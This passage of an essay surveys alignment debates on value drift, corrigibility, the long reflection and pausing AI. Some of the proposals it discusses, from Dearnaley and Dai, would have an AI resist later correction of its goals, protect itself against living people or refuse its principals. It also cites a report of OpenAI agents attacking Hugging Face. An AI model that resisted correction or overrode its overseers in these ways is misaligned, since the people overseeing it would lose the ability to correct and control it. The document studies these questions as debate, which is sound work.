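He conceded that people could probably solve the problem if they thought about it before building such AI. An AI that protects some earlier or wiser version of human values might well prevent those values from wandering. But it would sometimes have to refuse the people it served, and the AI that turns itself off would have to do so even if they begged it not to. So the objection mostly supports building something other than obedient AI.

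### Anchors, and what they cost

An anchor in this sense is a fixed standard, independent of what living people currently want, that stops an AI from following every change in their values. It is hard to choose one that doesn't also stop good changes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

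Dearnaley considered some simple anchors and found problems with all of them. An AI could try to serve the values people would have had without its influence, but those people don't exist, so it couldn't survey them. It could use the values of the late 2020s, which are well documented, but people in the 2020s have hardly thought about many of the questions that will matter later, and their views would be naive. Averaging values over a long period makes them change more slowly, but the toy model suggests that slower change only delays the result unless something also pulls the values back.

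His tentative compromise is to anchor the AI's goals to human biology. The AI would serve people's current values, but disregard changes caused by damage such as addiction, trauma or deception. Where current values left a choice open, it would consult evolved human instincts. Genetic changes to values would count only if the altered people could survive with Stone Age technology at least as well as their ancestors could, and changes made through brain implants would not count at all. Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, published in December 2025, again uses evolution to define human values, as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

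The compromise has some odd results. Dearnaley assumes, for the sake of argument, that psychopathy is mainly genetic and affects 2–4% of people. If a large majority voted to edit it out of the next generation, he would probably approve. But under his rule, which he admits is inconvenient here, the AI would have to keep giving weight to what psychopaths would have wanted, because psychopathy could evolve again in a population without modern technology.

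The rule also has the AI stop obeying living people in the cases where they have altered themselves most. To make the rule last, its designers would have to build it into a goal that the AI will not let anyone change. Dearnaley expects that if later generations tried to fix a mistake in it, the AI would resist them and win, which he calls a "posthumous veto". Yet the rule limits cultural change fairly loosely, so persuasive media, which he expects to take effect first, could still change people's values a great deal.

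Dai's December 2018 post proposed breaking the loop more completely by having the AI ultimately answer to idealized people instead. These people might be detailed software copies of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. The AI's final goal would be defined by the values this group would settle on after reflection. Running such a group would take far too much computing power at first, so the designers would advise the AI to learn from ordinary people in the meantime. If ordinary people became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealized group would want.

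Shah said he would often trust people who were in a situation over people who reasoned about it from somewhere safe. Christiano replied that the idealized copies of people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai added that they could do so when they were ready, whereas real people have to face events whenever they happen. Shah withdrew the objection. Another commenter pointed out that the copies would still have ordinary human weaknesses, so their advantage would come from their surroundings, and that if they were only predictions of how people would behave, they might judge worse than the originals.

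This design gives up much of the AI's obedience to living people. Shah first thought the AI would stop listening when real people began to contradict each other. Dai corrected him, because everyone might be corrupted in the same direction and agree perfectly. He wanted the AI to start working from the idealized values as soon as it could. Even before then, it should protect itself against living people, in case they became corrupt in ways it could not yet detect, and resist any attempt to change its final goal. If the designers had described the idealized group badly, people who noticed could not correct the AI.

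## The reply that obedience should come first and reflection can be protected

Other researchers would build obedient AI first, keep living people in charge rather than idealized ones, and use the AI to protect those people's thinking. Paul Christiano made the best case for this order while accepting much of Wei Dai's worry. In the 2018 thread under his definition of alignment, he said he would be happy to fund work on value corruption, and that it was one of the likeliest things he would work on himself if alignment came to seem unappealing.

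### Why obedience would come first

Much of the case depends on which mistakes people can undo. Suppose a country's citizens are losing interest in everything except the games their AI makes for them. If the AI is obedient, they can order it to stop. If it has its own goals and is far more capable than they are, they can't stop it, and what they later learn about their values will make no difference. Rohin Shah, who took part in the same thread, thought that mistakes by an AI that was trying to help were much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

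Christiano also thought that nobody has to know the best way to reflect on values until people are ready to do so. He allowed that helping them avoid errors might be more urgent.

Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realize fairly easily that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai agreed that realizing this was easy but thought that helping was much harder. He also pointed out that what counts as irreversible depends on what someone values. A person who cares only about reducing suffering might see any money not spent on preventing space settlement as a permanent loss. If an AI has very little idea of its owner's values, almost anything it does could be irreversible and high-impact by some standard.

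Shah replied that he meant something simpler, that the AI should mostly continue the status quo and ask before doing anything people would find crazy, much as employees know when to ask their manager. Another contributor, who was working on ways to measure an AI's impact, thought an AI could recognize a large impact without knowing anyone's values. This contributor's method penalizes an action for changing how well the AI could achieve various goals, and they reported unpublished experiments in which it worked even when those goals were random or very simple.

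This reply seems reasonable for sudden, dramatic actions, but it protects less against gradual corruption. If an AI rewrites a boy's favourite game every night, each night's change is very small, and by the second month the nightly rewriting is part of the status quo.

### Christiano's version of the drift argument

Dai told Christiano that he thought corruption by obedient AI was about as great a risk as AI with bad motives, but that he wasn't sure how to argue it with him. Christiano answered that such a large risk ought to have a positive argument behind it, and he wrote one himself:

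1. What people value may be very sensitive to changes in their surroundings.
2. If so, values could change quickly. The change within one generation might be enough to reduce the value of the future by 50%.
3. AI may speed up the changes that cause drift radically more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent drift. Christiano thought this plausible, "perhaps 50%".
4. People might use a good understanding of drift if they had one, so that it would do a lot to determine how much drift occurs.
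5. It would then matter greatly how much people understood when they developed AI, because several generations' worth of change might pass before they could improve on it.
6. Present understanding may be poor, and people may have a realistic prospect of a much better one.

The first step needs explaining because values have always changed, and most of us don't regard this as a disaster. Christiano suggested three ways change could still be a problem. Perhaps past changes were bad too, and we should care mainly about the particular values we have. Perhaps human values can withstand natural kinds of change but not new kinds. Or perhaps we should accept ordinary change because we have benefited from our ancestors' changes, but have no such reason to accept new kinds. The 50% loss applies only to change that people have no such reason to accept.

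Christiano remarked that this story depends on several things all being true. Suppose the first step has a 60% chance of being true (an invented figure). Using his two figures of 50% for the others, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15% of the future's value. Suppose also that research has a 50% chance of providing a better understanding of drift, and that there is a 50% chance people would use it. Even if that understanding then prevented all of the loss, research would save only 15% × 0.5 × 0.5, or a little under 4% of the future's value.

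The 15% measures how bad the problem is, while the 4% measures how much research could do about it. The last three steps affect only the 4%. Someone who doubts that research would help has a good reason to work on something else, but no reason to think human values are safe.

The estimated 15% expected loss may also be too low. If values lose half their worth in each generation, and three generations' worth of change pass before anyone learns how to prevent it, only an eighth of their worth is left and the expected loss rises to about 26%. Christiano's fifth step allows for several generations of change, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the loss repeats.

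Christiano's own summary of the case for worrying about disobedient AI also has several steps. With present understanding, AI might well not try to do what people want; the intentions of very capable AI would probably shape the future; understanding may not improve in time; and somebody may build the AI anyway. Each case is less likely to hold as a whole than its most alarming step, but this doesn't by itself show that value drift should rank below disobedience, so Christiano needed estimates to support that ranking.

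### How the estimates compare

Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years", which seems to mean years measured by how much thinking and change they contain. He guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the future's value. One third of 20% is nearly 7%, or about 0.3% a year over 20 years. He thought that trying to influence how society's values develop might be 10 times less cost-effective than working on alignment.

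Dai was much more pessimistic. Assuming superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years, he put the risk that well-motivated AI would corrupt human values at over 20%, and the risk from badly motivated AI at over 20% as well.

Dai, not Christiano, introduced a third figure in the thread, a 2% loss from value drift. He asked how Christiano could expect so small a loss while also believing that most people didn't care about preventing drift. Dai had apparently divided Christiano's 20% by ten. Christiano replied that the factor of ten was his estimate of cost-effectiveness, not of the total value at risk.

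Two problems can threaten equal amounts of value even though an extra researcher would make ten times as much progress on one as on the other. So Dai could be right about the size of the danger while Christiano is also right about which problem to work on.

The two men were also closer in practice than in their estimates. Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mainly on AI motivation, and none that he knew of working on value corruption. He argued that even if corruption were only a tenth as serious a problem, it should have at least two. Christiano was happy with roughly ten people on motivation for each one on value drift. By that ratio, the field needed two researchers on value drift, and Dai mainly asked Christiano not to discourage people who might take up the work.

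### Christiano's two objections

Christiano ranked the problem lower for two main reasons. The first was that people who care about drift already know roughly how to avoid it, if somebody has solved alignment. They can separate the development of their values from activities that put pressure on those values, such as making money and competing with rivals. In the extreme case, someone could live in isolation, perhaps after a period in cold storage, and reflect on their own schedule while obedient AI looked after their resources until they felt ready to take control.

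His second objection was that most people don't care about drift or think much about how their preferences change. A better theory would do little for people who didn't want to use it. He described trying to make them care as "a huge morass" in which one would compete with many other forces.

Dai thought research might be more useful if users don't mind much how their values develop, because the designers of their AI would then have more influence over the result and it would matter more that they knew what they were doing. He also expected it to be easier to persuade a fairly small number of designers to protect people's values than to persuade all the users to ask for protection. And if people care a little, they may accept protection that requires little sacrifice, which gives researchers a reason to reduce the sacrifice it requires.

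Christiano conceded that research could still help when people cared a little, and that those who cared a lot might find it particularly useful. But his second objection also creates a difficulty for his first. If only a few people will isolate themselves to reflect, the method protects only those few. Everyone else will go on changing under pressure, and their AI will faithfully act on whatever they come to want. (A small group of careful people might still do a great deal of good if they kept a share of the world's resources.)

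Shah thought that if the people in charge of AI agree that they need to work out how to reflect on values, a well-motivated AI would help them and they would probably succeed in time. He was very pessimistic that the AI would help if they didn't agree. He therefore saw the problem largely as one of social coordination, and was weakly optimistic that people would manage it.

Dai asked why the same optimism didn't make alignment less urgent, since people might also coordinate to delay AI until they had solved alignment. Shah replied that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas people had no settled habits yet about how to use advanced AI. Shah added that people find it easier to accept rules that bind only their future selves. Dai wondered whether someone could have said the same about AI development before it began. Dai's reply is strong because people could once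 have agreed on limits in advance and did not.

### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Christiano developed his first objection into a proposal. He described obedient AI as one step towards the broader goal of decoupling deliberation from competition. By deliberation he meant thinking about what we want, learning about the world and from each other, and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, winning elections, running advertisements and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whatever views and habits help them win, and he expected it to become faster and more complicated as AI systems took part.

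Suppose a religious farming community wants to spend a generation deciding whether its members may have brain implants that make them cleverer. Without obedient AI, it would probably have to decide sooner, because neighbours with implants would farm more efficiently, outbid it for land, and attract its more ambitious children. With AI as good as the neighbours', the community could leave the farming and bidding to its AI and take the time it wanted to decide. Eventually its members would contribute so little compared with the AI that it would hardly matter to the farm whether they worked.

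Everyone could instead agree to pause the competition, but Christiano thought that would be much harder, because they would have to stop any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Under his plan, competition continues, but people no longer have to change themselves to survive it.

The proposal also gives a stronger reason for building obedient AI first. If the most competitive AI had goals of its own, the community could keep its land only by giving power to a system that might later compete with it. Society would then end up with whatever goals the most capable AI tended to pursue. This kind of protection therefore requires obedient AI, though Christiano did not claim that obedience was enough.

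Persuasion was one problem Christiano didn't expect obedient AI to solve. The community will deliberate badly if it never talks to people with implants, since they know things it doesn't. But if it does talk to them, their AI can help them present their case very selectively and play on the members' fears. Christiano suggested that groups could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. He saw that separation was also dangerous, because one group might become hostile without the others being able to see it.

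The changing balance of power was another problem. Two groups might agree to treat each other with respect while neither knows which will become stronger. If they take twenty years to work out the details while their AI systems compete at full speed, the stronger group may by then see no reason to sign. Christiano suggested that they could quickly make a minimal agreement, such as a promise not to learn who had won until they had reached a better agreement.

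A commenter pointed out that the AI might also have to keep interrupting its owners, because in a strange enough situation they may not know what they want and the AI may be unable to work it out. If the community can keep its land only by selling its water to a company that makes implants, its AI will probably have to ask the members what to do, and they will have to think about competition after all.

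It is also unclear how long the protection could last. When a commenter asked whether others would wait for slow human deliberation before settling space, Christiano said he had been imagining a wait of ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but that this might not be realistic. His best guess was that some people would keep deliberating for years or decades, after very quickly reaching agreements that kept them from losing too much by being slow. He didn't think this was especially likely to be right. In the earlier illustration, where AI doubled the pace of reflection, people needed 40 years to clear the backlog even after technology had stopped advancing.

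### Whether competition keeps thinking sound

Christiano worried that his plan might protect people too well. People now lose out to competitors for some kinds of bad thinking, but they wouldn't if their resources were safe whatever they believed. Someone might never bother to think about what to do with a fortune. A community might argue so badly that it reached insane conclusions and never noticed. He found it a bit scary that the only remedy might be to wait for such people to snap out of it.

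Dai replied that perhaps people have deliberated as well as they have only because of competition, and hardly anyone knows how to do it without that pressure. He argued that our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match their rivals' standard of living. Some groups may have found good habits of reasoning by luck, and competition then spread them. Without competition, those habits might change as randomly as fashions in clothing.

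Christiano thought their difference was one of degree, and saw little evidence that societies would slide back permanently. He added that many of the worst declines seem to involve threats of violence or the loss of property rights, and that his plan would protect people from both. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. He pointed instead to declining standards in local political debate, and to people close to him who had become certain of election conspiracies and wouldn't change their minds when he argued with them.

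Neither kind of evidence is strong. We can't conclude from a few years of bad argument that people would fail to recover over centuries. And because history is full of competition, we can't use it to establish what people would do without competition.

Even if Dai is right about how the Enlightenment's habits spread, competition may also have done much more to correct mistakes about facts than mistakes about values. An army that misjudges the range of its guns will probably lose to one that gets it right, but an army can easily win while being wrong about whether it may enslave its prisoners. Good habits of argument help correct both kinds of mistake, however, so a community that lost them would probably reason worse about its values too.

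Christiano hoped people could keep some safer forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. He also thought careful groups could ask which of their choices would make them lose in open competition, and then check whether they still endorsed those choices. But he feared that most of us are not careful enough to do this unprompted.

When Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly, the two gave new estimates. Dai thought it was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from failures that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. These figures cover more than the effects of obedient AI, so they don't directly replace the earlier ones:

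| Estimate | Christiano | Dai |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: value lost, or risk, from badly motivated AI, if superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years | About 20% of value | Risk over 20% |
| 2018: risk that well-motivated AI corrupts values, on the same condition | No figure | Over 20% |
| 2018: cost-effectiveness of work on how values develop, compared with alignment | About one tenth | No figure |
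| 2021: potential value lost through bad deliberation of every kind | About 20% | Over 50% |

By 2021 Christiano rated the loss from bad deliberation as about as important as AI alignment. He guessed that people were investing 10 to 100 times less in the problem, which he called a strong initial case for giving it priority. He still expected to rank it lower than Dai did. But anyone who cites his factor of ten from 2018 as a reason to ignore value corruption should also mention this later view.

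Christiano thought the main danger behind the first 10% was that people would lock in a poor view. Suppose a father asks his AI to ensure that none of his descendants ever leaves the family's faith. An obedient AI might be able to arrange it. Christiano was inclined to restrict some such binding commitments, and admitted that this was paternalistic. Either the law would have to forbid them or the AI would have to refuse to carry them out, so protecting reflection may require some limits on obedience.

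### Obedience as a stepping stone

In his posts about instruction-following, Seth Herd puts obedience first in a different way. He hopes people will need obedient AI only for a while, and will use it to work out how to build AI aligned with human values. When he returned to the subject in 2025, he thought instruction-following was harder to achieve than he had first believed, but even more likely to be what developers would try.

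Some of the difficulties Herd found were technical. An AI whose main goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist any change to that instruction. If someone has told it to fetch coffee, a new order or a shutdown would stop it from doing so. Herd suggested giving it a ranked list of standing instructions, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new orders second, and the current task third, though he admitted this felt like a clumsy hack.

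He also called human unreliability a huge problem. An AI may follow instructions that are foolish, accidentally catastrophic or malicious, and the danger grows as more people control more AI systems. To reduce this danger, he suggested that the AI could predict the likely results of a major request and check with its principal before acting. He also suggested that governments could take control of the most capable AI early, and that the United States and China could agree to stop it from spreading, as the United States and Russia cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

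These measures do not deal with gradual value corruption. Suppose a government takes control as Herd proposes, its officials give only sensible orders, the AI accurately predicts the results of each one, and no rival gets hold of the AI. The officials could still stop caring what the public wants after fifteen years in which nobody has been able to refuse them anything. Concentrating control in fewer hands may make this more likely, though it also reduces the risk of war between many owners of powerful AI.

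Herd considers how an AI's goals might drift. A system that reasons about what its goals mean and remembers its conclusions may end up with different goals in effect, especially if its training gave it several that conflict. He doesn't apply this to the people who give the instructions, although they too will spend years reinterpreting what they want.

Obedient AI could still help as a stepping stone if people moved past it quickly, since their values would have little time to change. However, the people in charge would have to give up control, and Herd thinks that wanting to keep it is one reason they will choose obedient AI. They would also have to choose which values the new AI should serve. Dearnaley's feedback loop begins if the AI follows whatever people value at any given time, while fixing its values at the handover preserves any corruption that has already occurred. A commenter asked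 whether people could simply instruct the AI to act autonomously and do the right thing. That would make the transition much shorter, but only if the AI could tell what was right without relying on the people who had asked.

Max Harms's proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Herd thinks CAST is probably a better target than his own, because an AI with that single goal would have no reason to resist correction and no competing goals to reconcile. But he also says it does nothing to solve the problem of unreliable humans. CAST aims to keep the principal able to correct the AI, but it provides no standard for judging whether the principal has changed for the worse. The officials in the example could correct a corrigible AI just as easily in the fifteenth year as in the first, and might use that power to remove whatever still restrained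 them.

Corrigibility closes off one route to corruption if it includes a rule against manipulating the principal. It doesn't stop the principal from acquiring too much power, or protect him from other people's AI. Dai and Christiano had already discussed this limit. Dai listed three questions he thought were separate from how to make an AI corrigible: how to protect people against drift that AI causes, what an AI should do when its user has little idea how he wants his values to be influenced, and how it could competently help him with moral questions. Christiano agreed with the list, but considered all three significantly lower priorities than corrigibility.

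One contributor to these forums compared a corrigible AI under human control with an AI programmed to be moral. The contributor thought that technical failure was about equally likely with either, but that drift was a greater danger with the corrigible AI, because power corrupts people and a moral AI would try to protect them from it. This comparison depends on designers being able to give an AI good moral judgement. If they can't yet, people may have to accept a greater risk of drift to have an AI that they can still correct.

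## The reply that change should be slowed

A correctable AI gives people the chance to stop and think, but they may not take it. Some writers therefore propose slowing the changes AI brings, so that people's values have more time to adapt.

Slowing change can mean at least three policies. People could stop building more capable AI. They could let AI advance but hold back particular technologies, such as drugs or implants that alter what people want. Or they could allow nearly everything and postpone only irreversible decisions, such as giving software copies of people the vote.

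### What slowing does to the backlog

Holding back particular technologies gives people less change to think about and still lets them use AI to think about the rest. Postponing irreversible decisions leaves people with just as much to think about, but it stops them from doing things they can't undo before they've finished thinking. Stopping the development of more capable AI is harder to assess, because people would also lose whatever help that AI would have given them in thinking.

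In the earlier illustration, AI made technology advance at 10 times its old pace and reflection at 2 times, so a century's worth of change left a backlog of 80 years. If society slows AI and both paces halve, to 5 and 1, the same change takes 20 years instead of 10. People do 20 years' worth of reflection in that time, so the backlog is still 80 years. With technology at *a* times its old pace and reflection at *b* times, the backlog after a century's worth of change is 100 × (1 − *b*/*a*). Slowing AI therefore reduces the backlog only if it slows technology by a larger proportion than it slows reflection.

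It probably would. If moral progress depends on new generations, as Rohin Shah feared, reflection goes at about its old pace whatever AI does. On that assumption the results are:

| Pace of technology | Years taken by a century's worth of change | Backlog in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 90 |
| 5 times | 20 | 80 |
| 2 times | 50 | 50 |
| 1 time | 100 | 0 |

Slowing technology from 10 times its old speed to 5 times achieves very little here, and most of the benefit comes as it gets close to its old speed. But if people could always have coped with five times as much change as they faced, the same slowdown would remove the backlog altogether. So the case for a moderate slowdown depends on how much spare capacity people have, which nobody has measured.

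### Obedience and restraint

If a parliament voted to halt all work on drugs that change people's desires, obedient AI would stop the same day. But its obedience gives nobody a reason to call the vote. A drug company's AI will help the company lobby against the ban, and an equally obedient AI in another country will continue the research.

In a 2025 forum exchange, a commenter defended instruction-following partly because aiming AI directly at good values requires getting those values right on the first try, which he thought more dangerous than aiming for a period of reflection. The people he was answering replied that instruction-following does not determine what ends up happening. Both points seem right, because obedience keeps the choice open but people can still choose badly.

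Another forum contributor went further and called for a binding global moratorium on powerful AI, so that humanity could make progress in moral philosophy before deciding whether to go on. The contributor argued that as technology becomes more powerful, smaller moral errors can cause an atrocity. A child who doesn't know what she ought to want can do little harm with a foam sword, but a president in the same position can destroy a city with an atomic bomb. The contributor also argued that powerful AI could overwhelm the courts, elections and arguments by which people now muddle through their disagreements.

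### The long reflection

The best-known version of this idea comes from the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security?*, proposes a strategy for humanity in three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It has to stay low because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time.

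In the long reflection, people would work out what they ultimately want before doing anything that might permanently decide the matter. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave examples of the questions they would consider. One is how people should govern the planets they settled if they could leave the Earth. Another is whether everyone should keep certain qualities in common or go their separate ways if people could greatly alter their own bodies and ways of being.

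Estimates of how long this would take range from centuries to millions of years. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), attributes an estimate of centuries or more to Ord, thousands or millions of years to Wei Dai, and perhaps a million to MacAskill. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compared this to spending a few minutes on choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, though, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

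MacAskill wants so much time because intelligent and morally serious people have been confidently wrong. Aristotle thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to have good things in life. MacAskill expects that we are making mistakes just as deep.

MacAskill also considered a case in which people had obedient "lapdog AIs" running the economy and simply told them to find out what was right and do it. He thought this would be reckless because it would close off too many options, even though he is sympathetic to the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He would have the AI do moral philosophy, offer arguments, and perhaps create new experiences that people could learn from, while people made the judgements. People might hand over decisions gradually, over a very long time.

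MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal among others. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for Forethought, the research institute where he works, he calls the broader aim "viatopia". Forethought defines this as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview with Wiblin (2026), he added that power should be widely distributed in such a society. He thinks any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and would be less likely to improve them because nobody would push back.

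### Whether it needs a world government

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Since nobody decides on these changes, there is no decision to postpone. Preventing them for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thought such coordination would deserve to be called "world government".

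Hanson also expected the period of reflection to change the values it was meant to examine. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. He allowed that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important choices.

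In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker had already argued that the phases could not happen in that order. Stocker pointed out that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or one dominant power, and whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to settle. So is whether to make people cleverer so that they can reflect better.

Stocker also thought somebody would break the agreement. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains a great deal, each group has a reason to leave early. The more likely it seems that somebody will leave, the less the others gain by waiting, so they have more reason to leave too. 10,000 years is also about 500 generations, and nearly all of them would be giving things up for people they would never meet.

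These objections apply much more strongly to some versions of the proposal than to others. Ord told Fitch that many people would have other projects, and that the reflection would be a public conversation for anyone who wished to join. In a passage of his book that Hanson quotes, Ord asks for only the minimum binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, which is much less than a ban on practically irreversible change. But this milder version is more feasible partly because it protects less, since people who can do as they like while others debate may settle many of the questions before the debate is over.

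One reply from defenders of the long reflection in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's essay, was that a permanent reflection would be bad but still better than the alternatives, including extinction and a future in which economic pressure reshapes software copies of human brains until little of what we value is left. Hanson had described an economy of such copies in his book *The Age of Em*. A commenter who appears to be Hanson answered that he would prefer that future to an eternal reflection and that it contains a great deal he values, so the two sides partly want different things. He also doubted that any limits people imposed on that future after a long reflection would improve it.

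Defenders also denied that people find a static world so strange. For most of history, technology changed very slowly, and many people today vote against change. This makes a long pause more plausible, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would never want it to end.

A more important reply was that the reflection needs to prevent only changes that are irreversible in principle, and could allow many that are merely very hard to reverse. The writer who appears to be Hanson said there was no clear line between the two, because perhaps nothing short of total extinction is irreversible if people are willing to pay enough.

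A period of reflection that ruled out only strictly irreversible acts would do little about value drift, even if the line between reversible and irreversible were clear. Extinction is irreversible, but a change in what people want can nearly always be reversed in principle. If a country's citizens lost interest in everything except their games, the rule would leave them free to take up politics and friendship again, but it would do nothing to preserve their wish to do so.

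### Learning without trying

Another criticism is that people who stop the world to think will think badly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, commerce and scarcity reward people who understand the world and punish those who don't. Without these pressures, it argues, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe or because they help people signal the right loyalties. The essay notes that Japan shut itself off for a long period and, so far as its author knows, produced no great intellectual advance. It also predicts that without economic growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they would decide on their conclusions in advance and use moral arguments mainly as weapons.

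This objection resembles Dai's worry that people reason well only under competition, but it applies more strongly to the long reflection than to Paul Christiano's plan. Christiano would let AI systems keep competing while people thought, whereas a reflection that halted growth would stop much of the competition. The essay concedes that halting growth is only one interpretation of the proposal.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* suggests one replacement for these pressures. Societies could try different ways of living, and people moving from one to another would be some evidence that the second was better. The essay replies that MacAskill also wants to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. The United States might then have to close its borders just when many people wanted to move there, and migration figures would no longer reflect their wish to move.

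A commenter on the essay argued that people often become committed altruists out of something like desperation about the state of the world. In a reflection, somebody has already dealt with the emergencies, so people may never form such commitments. The commenter thought this was neither good nor bad in itself, but it means that a safe place to think also shapes what people care about.

Ord answers the general point about experience by arguing that trial and error can't work for existential catastrophes, because there is no second trial. He is clearly right about extinction. Most new technologies do allow a second trial, though, and nobody will learn what it is like to live with a brain implant by debating it. Letting one willing town try the implants for twenty years would teach everyone more. Mistakes about values fall in between, because people survive them but may no longer recognize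 them as mistakes. So the town's trial would be informative only if some people outside it kept their old views and could compare.

### Dai's preference for a long pause

Dai would prefer to pause AI development and use the time to increase human intelligence. He thinks most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way. If he is right, more time by itself might only let them reflect poorly for longer.

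The pause would have to allow people to raise intelligence by genetic means, one of the technologies that the argument about drift gives most reason to hold back. Dearnaley regarded genetic engineering as the technology most likely to separate values from their origins. Selecting for intelligence is presumably less dangerous than selecting for obedience or piety, but it may still change what children care about. The pause would also have to be very long, because children take about twenty years to grow up.

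Dai has other reasons for wanting a long pause. He suggests that the risks from AI are highly disjunctive, meaning that any one of many separate problems could ruin the outcome. These include conflicts between people's values, the corrupting effect of power, manipulation by AI, and the competition for status that shapes much of morality. If all of them need solving, a short pause may achieve little, and each extra year may help more than the one before.

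To see why, suppose there are ten such problems, and that people solve each one or fail independently of the others. Without a pause they have a 50% chance with each, and every year of pause adds five percentage points. These figures are invented:

| Years of pause | Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 70% | 2.8% |
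| 6 | 80% | 11% |
| 8 | 90% | 35% |

The first two years add half a percentage point, and the last two add 24 points. If there were only one problem to solve, any two years would add ten points.

The result depends on every problem being fatal by itself. If each unsolved problem destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, every two years of pause would preserve the same amount, so the value of a short pause would be proportional to its length. Value drift may well be a problem that destroys only part of the future's value. Someone who accepts Dai's list of problems but not his view that each could be ruinous has much less reason to dismiss a short pause.

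Others would pause later, arguing that a pause would do perhaps ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help with the problems. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. He suggested that an early one could set up the institutions and the precedent for later ones, and give researchers time to make AI good at philosophy, so that the next pause would achieve more. He also thought that many chances to improve the future exist only early in AI's development, and that without a pause now people would lose them for good. But he admitted that if people have the willpower for only one short pause, it isn't clear when they should pause.

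### Choosing what to slow

Pausing all AI is a blunt remedy. One forum contributor argued in 2025 that debates about progress confuse building more houses, power stations and railways with pushing ahead with technologies that alter the rules of social life. Building more changes life in fairly predictable ways, but altering the rules can disrupt cooperation, because people cooperate only when rules stay stable long enough to learn them. The contributor compared this with evolution, where the best rate of mutation falls as organisms become more complex. On this view, society should keep building freely but treat smarter-than-human AI as a choice that needs collective agreement.

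This is the most attractive form of the reply because it gives up little that people want, but it is hard to tell in advance which technologies belong on the list. The same contributor's favourite example of an unexpected effect is the car. A committee in 1910 would probably have grouped it with the railways, but it helped bring about the sexual revolution by letting young couples get away from watchful neighbours.

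Strong private demand is another obstacle to slowing change. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's essay imagined that scientists learn to stop ageing, and that a government funds research on Alzheimer's disease but bans any treatment that extends life beyond 120 years until philosophers have decided whether people should be ageless. The participant didn't think such a ban was realistic, and that seems right. Delay is easier when a technology is expensive to develop and offers individuals little. It would be harder for a drug that makes its users contented, because the drug would be inexpensive to develop and would offer them a lot.

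### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026, there were calls to slow AI, and companies paused some of their own work. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two". In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the Associated Press reported a wider pause in training its latest models. The US government resisted a general slowdown, and President Trump said the country was not going to put on the brakes.

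AI companies can pause for a while when something frightens them, but they haven't shown that they can pause together or for long. OpenAI said its concern was security and that it would resume when it had better safeguards. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. None of these measures is meant to give people's values time to adapt, and a company that pauses until its AI is secure will restart even if moral reflection has fallen far behind.

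A year or two is also very short compared with earlier moral debates. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord recalled that in the 1950s people hardly thought of the environment or animal welfare as moral matters. By 2020 schools were teaching both. He offered this as a hopeful example, and parts of the change were fast. Within ten years of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, all but one of the English-speaking countries had a cabinet member responsible for the environment. Even that could have taken up to ten years, five times as long as a two-year delay, and ordinary moral education took decades to change.

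In the earlier illustration, with reflection at twice its old pace, halting technological change for two years would clear four years of an eighty-year backlog. The pause would be more useful for reaching the kind of minimal agreement Christiano had in mind, in which governments settle only which decisions to postpone.

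## The reply that AI can help people adapt

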